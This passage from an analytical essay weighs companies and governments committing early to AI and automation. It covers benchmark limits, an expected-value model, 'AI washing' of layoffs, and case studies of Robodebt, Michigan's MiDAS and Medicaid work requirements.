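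Models with similar benchmark scores can also perform very differently at work. In Epoch's November round, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch's own tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose by 17 points within weeks while OpenAI's stayed the same. A firm that had committed to a supplier in October would have had very different results that autumn depending on which one it chose.

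A time horizon also describes tasks that a model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success but 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%. An office that decides benefit claims might need a 99% success rate.

The gap may be wider in real workplaces. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At 80% success, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real-world performance doubled every four months, closing a 33-fold gap would take about 20 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than the projections. Critics have questioned the choice of index and pointed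 out that some real tasks may be impossible.

Extrapolating a trend is risky even on METR's own tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A manager who saw the first jump and expected the second to happen as quickly could find that it takes longer.

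Progress is hardest to forecast on work that requires judgment, because nobody can check the results automatically. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Newer models still reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

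The remaining weaknesses are also becoming harder to describe. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that AI still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and invented facts are no longer the main reason. A manager's quick trial is therefore less likely to reveal these weaknesses.

AI can also improve faster than expected. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. A firm that ruled out AI for a similar task in the spring would have been wrong by the autumn.

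The best evidence about a firm's own task is how well AI does that task. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends choosing tasks that people do regularly, trying AI on them, and repeating the trial as models improve. When Epoch researcher Anson Ho did this in February 2026, AI failed every task, and Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Such a forecast may well be right, but a company can't rely on it for savings it has already budgeted for next April.

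### When committing early pays

Much of the disagreement fits into a short calculation. Let p be the chance that the capability arrives in time, G the gain from being early if it does, and L the loss if it doesn't. Committing now pays if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

Suppose a company puts the chance of success at 70%, the gain from success at £10 million and the loss from failure at £15 million. The expected gain is £7 million and the expected loss is £4.5 million, so the company should commit. Suppose failure would also cost its customers £20 million, through lost payments and time spent correcting errors. Including their losses raises the total loss to £35 million and the expected loss to £10.5 million, so committing is no longer worthwhile.

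The managers and their critics may agree completely about the technology and still reach opposite conclusions, because the managers count only the company's losses. How much this matters depends on p (amounts in millions of pounds):

| Chance of arriving in time | Expected gain (G = 10) | Expected loss to the company (L = 15) | Expected loss including customers (L = 35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 17.5 |
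| 70% | 7 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

If p is 90%, the company should commit whether or not it counts customers' losses, and if p is 50%, it should wait either way. Counting those losses changes the answer only when p is between 60% and about 78%. But if a failure would do much more damage, so that L is £200 million, counting them changes the answer for any p from 60% to about 95%. The decision also depends on the estimate of p. A manager who relies on benchmark trends might estimate 90%, while one who runs a trial on the company's own work might estimate 50%.

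The point of the cost-of-delay argument is that anyone who counts customers' losses should also count their gains. If customers would gain £8 million from getting a better service sooner, G rises to £18 million and the expected gain to £12.6 million. That is more than the expected loss of £10.5 million, so committing is worthwhile again. Some critics would reject this calculation altogether, because the customers who gain may not be the ones who lose, and nobody asked either group whether to take the risk.

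The rule also compares committing now only with never committing. Suppose that waiting six months would cost £3 million of the £10 million gain but would show whether the system works. The company would then go ahead only if it worked, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 7 = £4.9 million. The expected gain from committing now is 7 − 4.5 = £2.5 million, and it would be lower if it included other people's losses. Waiting is better unless it would cost more than about £6.4 million. Rapid progress in AI can be a reason to wait, because the company will find out sooner whether its system works.

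Whether committing early is reasonable also depends heavily on how much of the loss the organisation can reverse. Suppose the company keeps its old process running as a fallback. This costs £2 million whether or not the deployment fails, but reduces the total loss from a failure from £35 million to £12 million. Without the fallback, the expected result of committing is a loss of £3.5 million. With it, the expected result is a gain of £1.4 million (7 − 3.6 − 2).

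When there is no fallback, some losses are easier to reverse than others. A company can easily move a launch date back, and can sometimes rehire people after job cuts, though slowly. An agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, but it can't restore a home the claimant lost in the meantime.

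## The view that AI is the excuse and not the cause

Some critics argue that many companies cut jobs to save money and then credit AI, a form of AI washing. They doubt that managers who credit AI for the cuts really expect it to do the work, though most other critics and defenders of early commitments assume so. They also argue that some public-service systems that hurt people did what their owners wanted. If these critics are right, better AI or a later launch would have prevented little of the harm.

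### Why a company would blame AI

The research firm Forrester has repeatedly argued for this view. In its 2025 survey, 75% of business leaders agreed that AI isn't a replacement for employees, yet 58% had slowed their hiring until they knew more about how AI would affect them. Forrester takes the gap as a sign that companies are using AI as cover, though some of those leaders may simply have been cautious. In IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs*, Forrester analyst J.P. Gownder estimates that in nine out of ten cases where executives blame AI for layoffs, the AI capability does not exist.

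Executives have good reasons to blame layoffs on AI. Rumage (2026) interviewed Peter Cohan, who teaches management at Babson College, for *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it 'AI Washing'?* Cohan said that a company that blames tariffs risks an attack from the Trump administration, and if it admits to falling sales, investors may sell its shares. Blaming AI makes a company look innovative, so Cohan called it "the least bad reason companies can use". Fortune (2026) reports that Oxford Economics, a consultancy, suspects some firms of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when they actually hired too many people.

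Amazon has given more than one explanation for its job cuts. In June 2025 its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that the company expected to need fewer corporate employees because AI would make it more efficient. Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts that October and 16,000 more in January 2026. But after the October announcement Jassy said the cuts were "not really AI-driven, not right now at least", and blamed the company's culture and too many layers of staff. *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) notes that Amazon was also looking for savings while it planned more than $200 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it related to AI data centres. Spending on AI can therefore lead to job cuts even when AI does none of the work.

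As Zillman points out, Forrester also uses "AI washing" for companies that cut jobs because they expect too much of AI too soon. Those companies are mistaken rather than dishonest, because they sincerely expected AI to do the work when they cut the jobs in advance.

### Counting the job cuts blamed on AI

Journalists usually quote figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. US employers named AI as a reason for 20,992, or 28%, of the job cuts they announced in November 2026, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). In October they named it for 1,265. From January to November they named it for 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, reports that employers announced 692,510 cuts for all reasons over that period,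 41% fewer than a year earlier.

Challenger records the reason an employer gives for job cuts and does not verify it. If an insurer announces 1,000 job cuts and gives AI as the reason, Challenger attributes all 1,000 to AI, even if the insurer would have made 900 of them anyway. Challenger also counts cuts when they are announced, so its total may include some that never happen.

The count rose 16-fold between October and November because consumer goods makers and insurers began to cite AI in large numbers, not because AI became that much better at replacing people. Procter & Gamble, for example, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030 and gave AI as one of its reasons. A count that includes plans like this partly measures what companies expect of AI over the next few years.

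A wider definition gives a much higher share. The website Layoffs.fyi had recorded more than 127,000 layoffs at technology companies in 2026 and linked more than 97,000 of them, about 76%, to AI when TechTarget (2026) consulted it. The AI-linked figure includes cuts that companies made to pay for AI or because AI had disrupted their market.

Since March 2025, New York has let employers tick a box for "technological innovation or automation" on the layoff notices they must file by law. According to Rumage, Wired found that none of the 160 companies that had filed notices, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked it. This fits the view that AI is an excuse for layoffs, but a company that cuts jobs because it expects AI to do the work next year could also honestly leave the box empty.

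Laid-off workers rarely blame AI either. James and Pendell's *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing* describes a Gallup survey from early 2026 in which 1% of them named AI or automation as the main reason for their layoff. Many others mentioned restructuring or cost-cutting and may not have known whether AI influenced those decisions.

### What labour data can and can't show

Economists have found little effect of AI on employment as a whole. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares workers by how exposed their occupations are to AI. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points among the least exposed. In US Census data, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected employment, and gains were as common as losses. Young workers may be an exception.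 Their employment has fallen in exposed occupations such as software development and customer service, although higher interest rates and remote work may explain part of the fall.

AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale, but managers who give it as the reason for layoffs may still be sincere. Suppose one company cuts 100 jobs because it expects AI to take over the work next year, and another cuts 100 to save money and blames AI. Both companies now have 100 fewer workers and no AI doing their jobs, so they look the same in employment data. Telling them apart requires evidence of what their managers expected.

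### Whether companies really bet on future AI

Thomas Davenport, a professor at Babson College, and Laks Srinivasan, head of the Return on AI Institute, asked executives directly. Their survey, from December 2025, covered 1,006 C-suite executives (chief executives, finance chiefs and others at that level) in 11 countries and 32 industries. Harvard Business Review published the findings in January 2026. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the main answers:

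- 39% had made low to moderate headcount reductions in anticipation of AI.
- 21% had made large reductions in anticipation of AI.
- 29% were hiring fewer people in anticipation of future AI.
- 2% had made large reductions related to actual AI implementation.

Tom's Hardware's *Claimed 1,100% increase in AI-driven layoffs in 2025 might be misleading* gives a figure of over 600 executives, which combines the 39% and the 21% for a total of 60%. HRTech Cube's *Study* gives a larger figure, reporting that nearly 90% of organisations have "reduced or frozen hiring". This seems to add the 29% that hired fewer people to the 60% that cut jobs.

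The survey is good evidence that executives act on expectations, but some of the claims based on it go too far. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* quotes the researchers' report as saying that reductions in anticipation of AI are "thirty times" those from actual implementation. That figure is based on anticipatory reductions of every size (60%) but only large reductions after implementation (2%). Comparing only large reductions gives about ten times. The report also describes the anticipatory reductions as "actual or planned", so some may not have happened yet. The institute's sponsor, Scaled Agile, promotes its own model for adopting AI, as ERP Today's *Companies Are Acting on AI Value They Haven’t Realized Yet* shows. Executives who use AI as an excuse in public may also do so when they answer a survey.

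A survey by Resume.org, a website for job seekers, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Of the 1,000 US hiring managers surveyed, also in December 2025, 59% said their companies present layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven. According to HR Dive, they do this because it "plays better with stakeholders than saying the real reason is financial constraints". That wording combines two claims, so a manager who agreed that the company emphasised AI also had to agree that money was the real reason. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles.

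The two results are compatible, because a company can be short of money and still believe that AI will do the work. If both surveys had covered the same companies, at least 19% (60 + 59 − 100) would have both cut jobs in anticipation of AI and used AI to cover for financial constraints.

McKinsey's surveys give some reason to think many managers sincerely expect AI to reduce headcount. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected it to do so at their organisations within a year. In 2026, only 14% reported that it had, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, yet 39% expected a reduction in the year ahead. Managers who only wanted an excuse for past layoffs would not need to predict further reductions.

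### AI investment and job cuts

*90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes a study of hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements by US public companies over five years. As companies announced AI investments more often, they also announced job cuts caused by AI more often. Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, concludes that companies treat job cuts as part of their AI strategy. Managers who have spent heavily on AI need to show a return, and the quickest way is to cut the wage bill.

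The correlation fits this explanation, but it would also appear if companies were cutting jobs to pay for AI. Ma found that some companies began layoffs before they invested, to free up money. The correlation could also reflect fashion, since a company that would once have announced a new computer system and a restructuring may now announce an AI investment and AI layoffs, with the same number of jobs lost. A stronger test would compare companies that invested similar amounts and check whether those that cut staff had introduced AI into the jobs they cut.

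Ma and his colleagues also found that share prices hardly moved on average when companies announced these layoffs. If executives blame AI to please investors, the tactic often doesn't work, although the shares might have fallen if the executives had blamed weak sales instead.

### Systems that did what their owners wanted

Critics of welfare policy make a similar argument about governments. Philip Alston, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, argued in a 2019 report that governments had often used digital systems to cut welfare budgets and narrow eligibility. On this view, when a system stops thousands of payments, the government may have intended that result.

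Nebraska's early Medicaid figures show the difference between harm caused by a policy and harm caused by a system. The law itself excludes the 43 people who did not meet the work requirement, so better software would not have helped them. A much larger group had not supplied proof, and better data matching might have kept some of them insured.

Delaying a rollout doesn't help either if the method is unlawful. Another year of testing could have made Robodebt's calculations more accurate, but income averaging would still have been unlawful.

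Some agencies benefit from their systems' mistakes, even though they don't want them. Suppose a system makes 500 overpayments and 500 wrongful refusals a month. The agency looks for the overpayments and recovers most of them, but corrects a refusal only if the claimant appeals. If half the claimants never appeal, the agency keeps the money from 250 wrongful refusals a month. The finance department has little reason to fix this, even though nobody designed the system to do it.

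### Why an excuse can do the same damage

A strong reply from people who worry about early commitments is that a layoff removes the same staff whether or not anyone believed in the AI. Suppose the service in the earlier example, which needs 200 workers to handle 10,000 contacts a day, has to save money. Its managers dismiss 40 workers and announce that AI will take over their work, though they have no such system. The backlog grows by 2,000 contacts a day, as fast as it did when the managers sincerely overestimated AI.

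Blaming layoffs on AI can also push a company to deploy whatever system is available, because executives who have told investors that AI is doing the work now need some AI to show them, and the remaining staff need help with the backlog. In Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts*, Gownder warns that without a mature system in place it could take 18 to 24 months to replace a person with AI, "if it even works". A company that starts building after the layoffs is short of staff during that period, and some companies have already rehired people they let go.

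But some of these cuts don't harm customers. If the service had employed 250 people to do the work of 200, it could lay off 50 without making anyone wait longer, whatever its managers said about AI. Companies that hired too many people during the pandemic may be in this position.

### Telling an excuse from a bet

Anyone trying to prevent the next failure needs to know whether the company cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work or used AI as an excuse. Evidence that the system wasn't ready might have persuaded the company to keep its staff if it was relying on AI, but not if it would have cut the jobs anyway.

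| Evidence | If the company bet on AI | If AI was the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| How managers chose the number of jobs | They estimated how much work AI would do | They started from a savings target |
| Which jobs they cut | Jobs whose tasks AI was meant to take over | Jobs across the company, including many that AI doesn't affect |
| What they did beforehand | They ran trials, signed contracts and planned the handover | They did little or nothing |
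| What they did when the AI was late | They delayed the cuts or rehired | They went ahead unchanged |

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market firm Lightcast, advises companies to start by defining the problem AI might solve and how they will measure success. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) adds that if a company can't name the work its plan changes, the plan looks much like ordinary cost-cutting.

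Dated internal documents are usually better evidence than public statements. If a finance department sets a savings target of £10 million in March, and the first estimate of what AI could save, made in May, is exactly £10 million, the estimate was probably made to fit the target. How managers respond when the AI is late is weaker evidence, because a company that sincerely expected the AI to work may no longer be able to afford to rehire.

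The motives are often mixed. Nearly a third of chief executives in a survey by the benefits firm Businessolver said that trimming headcount was their key objective in deploying AI, according to CIO Dive. For them, saving money is the reason to use AI. Even then, AI can affect which jobs are cut. Suppose a company has to cut 100 jobs to save money. Without AI, it might have cut 20 of them from customer service, but it cuts 60 because it expects a chatbot to replace those workers. Customers then have 40 fewer people to help them because of the company's bet on the chatbot, even though it would have cut 100 jobs anyway.

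## Benefits systems: did the savings target cause the harm?

Some of the fullest records of automated decisions that hurt people come from benefits agencies, because courts and inquiries made officials hand over their emails and legal advice. Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud both produced wrong results for two years or more while the people affected complained. American states are now building work checks for Medicaid, by a deadline Congress set before anyone had designed them. In each case the government expected to save money or collect more of it. Robodebt used simple arithmetic and Michigan's system followed programmed rules, but a few states plan to use AI in their Medicaid checks.

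### How Robodebt turned wages into debts

Australians on benefits had to report what they earned each fortnight, and their payments fell as their earnings rose. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared these reports with tax office records for years. It found about 300,000 mismatches a year, but its staff could investigate only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious.

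Robodebt dispensed with most of the investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission sets out how it worked:

1. The software took a person's total wages for the year from tax office records.
2. It divided the total by 26 to get an average for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, it treated the difference as undeclared income.
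4. The department invited the person to prove otherwise, and demanded repayment from anyone who didn't.

A warehouse worker might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting zero income. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which wrongly attributes A$1,000 of income to each fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in total.

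The size of the resulting debt depends on the benefit rules. If the benefit were A$600 a fortnight and fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, a fortnightly income of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the department would demand back A$5,850 of the A$7,800 it had correctly paid.

The tax office's total for the year was right, so checking the data for mistakes would not have revealed the problem. Averaging is reliable for someone who earns the same amount all year, but people with steady full-time wages rarely claim benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes, found in 2023 that many recipients' earnings varied a lot from one fortnight to the next. It concluded that the method gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules in the Social Security Act.

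The fourth step made the error hard to correct. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, so someone who received a notice in late 2016 might have needed payslips from six years earlier. Anyone who had thrown them away, or whose employer had closed, could owe money because of a calculation no staff member had checked.

### How the scheme survived its warnings

The Department of Human Services sent the proposal, one of four ideas for catching overpayments, to Scott Morrison, then the Minister for Social Services, on 12 February 2015. Morrison authorised further work on 20 February. The Expenditure Review Committee, the Cabinet committee that decides on spending, approved the plan on 25 March, only 41 days after the department first submitted it. The pilot began in April, after the government had committed itself to the saving.

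A second department, Social Services, had already advised that using averaging in this way was unlawful. The paper that went to the committee mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. It was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio, so ministers are unlikely to have had time to find the omission.

The online system replaced the manual one from July 2016. The government estimated that the new system could send 20,000 notices a week, about as many cases as staff had previously investigated in a year. By the end of 2016, recipients were complaining publicly that the debts were wrong, and some critics suggested that averaging was unlawful.

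In January 2017 the Department of Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements. This was a good opportunity to reconsider the method, but according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the department worked on problems with recipients' experience of the rollout. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was also examining the scheme. In April the Ombudsman concluded that it complied with the law, and the department restarted it.

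The Ombudsman had based that conclusion on false information. Holmes found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not tell them about the 2014 legal advice. The Ombudsman later received the advice with a false explanation that the department had since changed how it planned to use averaging. Holmes also found that a second piece of legal advice, from 2017, was wrong and that the lawyer who wrote it had come under pressure.

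In its 2018 budget, the government extended the data matching into 2021 and counted on recovering a further A$373 million. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. That November, five years after the first legal warning, the government announced that it would stop raising debts on averaged income alone.

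### What Robodebt cost

In September 2019, the agency running Robodebt said it had spent A$606 million on the scheme and recovered A$785 million. That left a gain of A$179 million, about a tenth of the A$1.7 billion the government had expected from the whole package.

Repayments then erased even that gain. In May 2020 the government promised to repay 470,000 debts in full. The Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021 that included A$751 million in repayments and cancelled unpaid debts. Subtracting the repayments from the 2019 gain gives a loss of roughly A$570 million, before the costs of legal action and several inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted a chapter to the economic costs and described the projected savings as unreal.

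Refunds did not undo all the harm. Some people had gone without money for years while repaying debts they didn't owe. At a Senate hearing in August 2020, a senator read out letters from two mothers whose sons had died by suicide after receiving notices. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the Department of Human Services, had denied at an earlier hearing that the scheme had led to suicides.

Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which heard from more than 40 witnesses and published its findings in March 2026. It found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The finding about Withnell helps explain why Social Services, which had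 called the method unlawful, worked on a submission that didn't mention it.

The commission cleared Morrison, Campbell and two other officials, Catherine Halbert and Annette Musolino, of corrupt conduct. It concluded that Morrison, as minister, had relied on advice from the departments. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use some of their most important admissions and the remaining evidence was too weak.

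### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had strong reasons to want more money when it commissioned its automated system, MiDAS. Carr reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that unemployment in the state had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the state cut spending by $3 billion between 2009 and 2011. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. State auditors found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

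The agency hired private suppliers to build MiDAS, a system that would check people's eligibility for benefits and detect fraud. It went into use in 2013. When MiDAS found a discrepancy in a claim, it could issue a finding of fraud without any member of staff examining the case. But discrepancies can have innocent causes. An employer may have entered the wrong date, or a claimant may have misunderstood a question.

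A later review of 22,427 fraud findings concluded that 93%, or nearly 21,000, were wrong. According to Carr, about 40,000 people in total were wrongly accused between 2013 and 2015. When claimants challenged the accusations, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence.

A system can have a 93% error rate among its fraud accusations and still judge most claims correctly. Imagine 100,000 claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. The software catches all 1,000 and clears 85,700 of the 99,000 honest claimants, so it gets 86.7% of claims right. But it also accuses the other 13,300 honest people, so 93% of its 14,300 accusations are false. When fraud is rare, accuracy across all claims can be high even if most accusations are false, so managers need to know how many of the accusations are true.

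The agency stopped people's benefits and pursued them for the money. Carr describes claimants who lost homes, cars and wages, went bankrupt, or couldn't rent a home because of their credit records. The agency changed the system in 2015, and the state reimbursed some of the money it had taken. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million for about 3,000 people who had sued and had waited nearly nine years. That was an average of under $7,000 each before any legal fees.

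### The Medicaid deadline

When Arkansas briefly introduced a Medicaid work requirement, most of the people who lost coverage had failed to submit paperwork correctly and on time, according to KFF Health News. Congress nevertheless gave most states less than 18 months, from July 2025 to January 2027, to build a much larger national version.

States objected early. In October 2025, KFF published answers from 42 of them. Some called the deadline unrealistic and said it raised the risk of errors that would cause people to lose coverage. Buying a new computer system often takes a long time, and some states were already replacing theirs. Several also worried that they would have to redo work if they guessed the federal requirements wrong.

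They had to guess for most of the next year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees the programme, did not publish its rule, *Medicaid Program Community Engagement Requirement for Certain Individuals* (2026), until 3 June 2026, seven months before the deadline. In March, 21 states still had no definition of "medically frail", the category that exempts people who are too ill to work.

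Nather and Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration delays Medicaid work requirements by six months*, report that in October a federal court struck down the rule's requirement that chronically ill people prove their condition significantly limits their ability to work. States had nine weeks left to adapt their forms, training and software.

The best protection against paperwork errors is to use data that the state already has, so that most people don't need to prove anything. But in a later KFF survey, more than half of the states said they didn't have time to add new data sources. Some states turned to AI. Maryland and New Mexico planned to use it to analyse medical claims, while Arkansas, Missouri and Oklahoma planned to use it to help people identify and upload documents.

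These uses carry different risks. If a tool for uploading payslips fails, it can waste someone's time, but they may still be able to get help from a person. If software misses a serious illness in someone's medical claims, they may not know that they qualify for an exemption, and so may lose coverage without realising they could contest it.

Suppliers that run the states' eligibility systems also pledged more than $600 million in free or discounted technology and services, a CMS official told states. These pledges help with the cost, but testing still takes time.

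On 13 November 2026, CMS offered states an "optional hold harmless period" until 30 June 2027. States must still check everyone who applies or comes up for renewal, but they need not refuse or remove anyone solely for failing the work requirement. CMS urged states to test the whole process and make sure that data matching, letters and decisions work together, including when records are missing or contradict each other.

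The grace period works much like shadow running, but people have less reason to reply to a request for proof while it lasts. A state may find in the spring that thousands of people ignored its letters, but not know how many would have replied if their coverage had been at risk.

### Early results from Nebraska

Nebraska chose to start eight months before the deadline. It applied the Medicaid work requirement to new applicants from 1 May 2026, a month before the federal rule appeared, and to people already enrolled from 1 July. In May it sent letters to about 75,000 people, and their calls clogged the state's helpline, according to Tradeoffs' *Meet the Man Launching Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements Months Early* (2026).

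Nebraska's Medicaid director expected to check 74% of people automatically from income and health data (Becker's, *Nebraska begins Medicaid purge as work rules kick in*). If 75,000 people were subject to the work requirement, about 19,500 would have to prove their status themselves. The director also estimated that about 200 people would lose coverage on 1 August.

Nebraska released its first figures in September. Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Nebraska Releases First Data on Medicaid Work Reporting Requirement* (2026) reports that at least 1,090 people had lost coverage or been unable to get it because of the requirement. They include 533 people whose coverage the state refused to renew in July and August, 92% of them because of missing information.

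The true total may be much higher. The state refused coverage to another 4,434 applicants for "any other reason", a category it had not explained. If paperwork for the work requirement caused all of those refusals, the total would be over 5,500.

The same figures show that automatic checks can work well for some people. Of the 2,449 who kept their coverage because they were working or doing another approved activity, 97% had a monthly income of at least $580, which is 80 hours' pay at the federal minimum wage. A state can often confirm such income from wage records without asking the person for anything. People whose work is irregular, unpaid or missing from those records are more likely to have to send in proof. Robodebt also went wrong mainly for people with irregular earnings, though for a different reason.

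About 61% of those who kept their coverage were exempt, mostly because they were parents or medically frail. This implies that about 6,300 people kept it in total. Nebraska therefore refused to renew coverage for about 8% of the people it checked. Fewer than 1% lost coverage because the state established that they didn't meet the requirement, while about 7% lost it for lack of information.

Nobody knows how many of that 7% were entitled to stay on Medicaid. Some may have found other insurance, moved away, or not replied because they knew they didn't qualify. But clinics and advocacy groups told Rachana Pradhan of KFF Health News that the rollout had been full of problems. *Nebraska rushed Medicaid work rules* (Pradhan, 2026) describes a man in Omaha who learned from a hospital, shortly after he was diagnosed with kidney cancer, that he no longer had Medicaid.

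SNAP, a related programme that helps poorer Americans buy groceries, suggests how much worse a rollout can go. The 2025 law also extended SNAP's existing work requirement. ABC News' *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over new work requirements* (2026) reports that participation fell by 14% nationally between June 2025 and August 2026, faster than the Congressional Budget Office had forecast. In Arizona it fell by about half, and state officials blamed their own difficulties in introducing the new rules.

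### Which states took the delay

States have until 11 December 2026 to tell the federal government whether they will use the grace period. *4 states planning to delay Medicaid work rules enforcement* (Casolo, 2026) listed California and Connecticut among the first to say they would. A day later, *Announced Delays in Medicaid Work Requirements Enforcement* (Varela Consulting Group, 2026) counted four states and the District of Columbia. By 24 November, about a dozen states had announced they would use it, according to ABC News.

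On the same day, Casolo (2026) reported a larger number in *19 states push for 6-month delay in Medicaid work requirement implementation*, with 19 states and the District of Columbia pushing for a delay. Pushing for a delay may not mean formally choosing one, so the final list could be shorter or longer.

Iowa, which had planned to begin on 1 December, said it would not use the grace period. Anna Sever of Conduent, a contractor that helps several states run their Medicaid systems, told the Associated Press that many states were prepared but some were vulnerable because their computer systems were decades old or their plans were out of date. Joan Alker, who runs the Georgetown centre, said there was "simply no way for states to do this right".

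### Whether the promises were to blame

The three-part test for blaming a promise gives different answers in the three cases.

| Case | Promise before proof | Warnings reached people who could act | Promise explains why they didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Yes | Yes, but not the Cabinet committee | Probably, for keeping it going; less clear for starting it |
| MiDAS | A need for money, but no dated target | Complaints after launch | Not shown |
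| Medicaid | Yes | Yes | Partly, for states that waited for the deadline; no, for Nebraska |

In the Robodebt case, the first legal warning came four months before the Cabinet committee approved the plan, so officials can't have ignored it to protect a budgeted saving, because the government hadn't yet promised one. They may instead have kept the warning out of the Cabinet paper to get the saving approved, since ministers who knew that the plan needed a change in the law might have rejected it or waited for Parliament.

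By January 2017 the saving was in the budget, and admitting that the method was unlawful would have meant giving it up and refunding what the department had already collected. This fits escalation of commitment well. But the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found so little direct evidence that it had to reconstruct much of the story from emails and briefing papers. A wish to protect colleagues or careers could have led to the same concealment.

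A more basic objection is that a slower launch would not have helped, because averaging was itself unlawful. The 2017 pause supports this, since the department gained time and then restarted the scheme with the same method.

The objection is right that a later launch date would not have been enough. It doesn't follow that the scheme was ready and merely illegal, since readiness includes a legal basis. Officials knew in 2014 that the scheme lacked one. If Cabinet had refused to count any saving without a written legal opinion, it would probably have learned of the problem before it committed itself. (Australia has since changed its budget process.)

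Making the scheme lawful would not have made it fair. If Parliament had passed an act allowing income averaging, the department would still have billed the warehouse worker A$5,850 based on income the worker never earned. Comparing a few hundred averaged incomes with people's actual payslips would have shown how often averaging caused such errors.

To make the scheme lawful and accurate, the government had to obtain evidence of what people had earned each fortnight, as it agreed to do in November 2019. But gathering evidence takes staff time, which is why the old system had handled only about 20,000 cases a year. Much of the projected saving came from skipping that work, so the government could not have fixed the method and still saved as much as projected. In that sense the savings target helped cause the harm, though its size mattered more than its date.

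All three governments also stood to gain from some of their systems' errors. A Senate committee that examined Robodebt noticed that the harder it was for people to prove their real income, the more money the department collected. Michigan's agency could collect repayments and penalties from people who had done nothing wrong, unless they appealed. Under the Medicaid law, the federal government saves as much when an eligible person loses coverage after missing a letter as when a state removes someone who doesn't qualify.

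MiDAS is strong evidence that premature automation can hurt people, but it only weakly supports the claim that a promise of savings caused the harm. The agency badly needed money, and Carr lists raising revenue among the system's purposes. However, Carr does not describe a savings figure that the agency had promised, and gives no figures for the system's cost, its penalty income or any staff cuts when it went live. Evidence that managers dismissed fraud investigators before the first results came in would greatly strengthen the case against them. Without it, we can't rule out that the agency simply trusted software it hadn't tested properly.

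In the Medicaid case, the promise and the warnings are both on the public record, and the deadline clearly limited what many states could do. Within two weeks of the federal government relaxing it, about a dozen states said they would use the extra time. This suggests the deadline had been an obstacle, though not in every state. California and Connecticut have Democratic governors, whose party opposes the requirement, so they might have taken any delay even if their software had worked perfectly.

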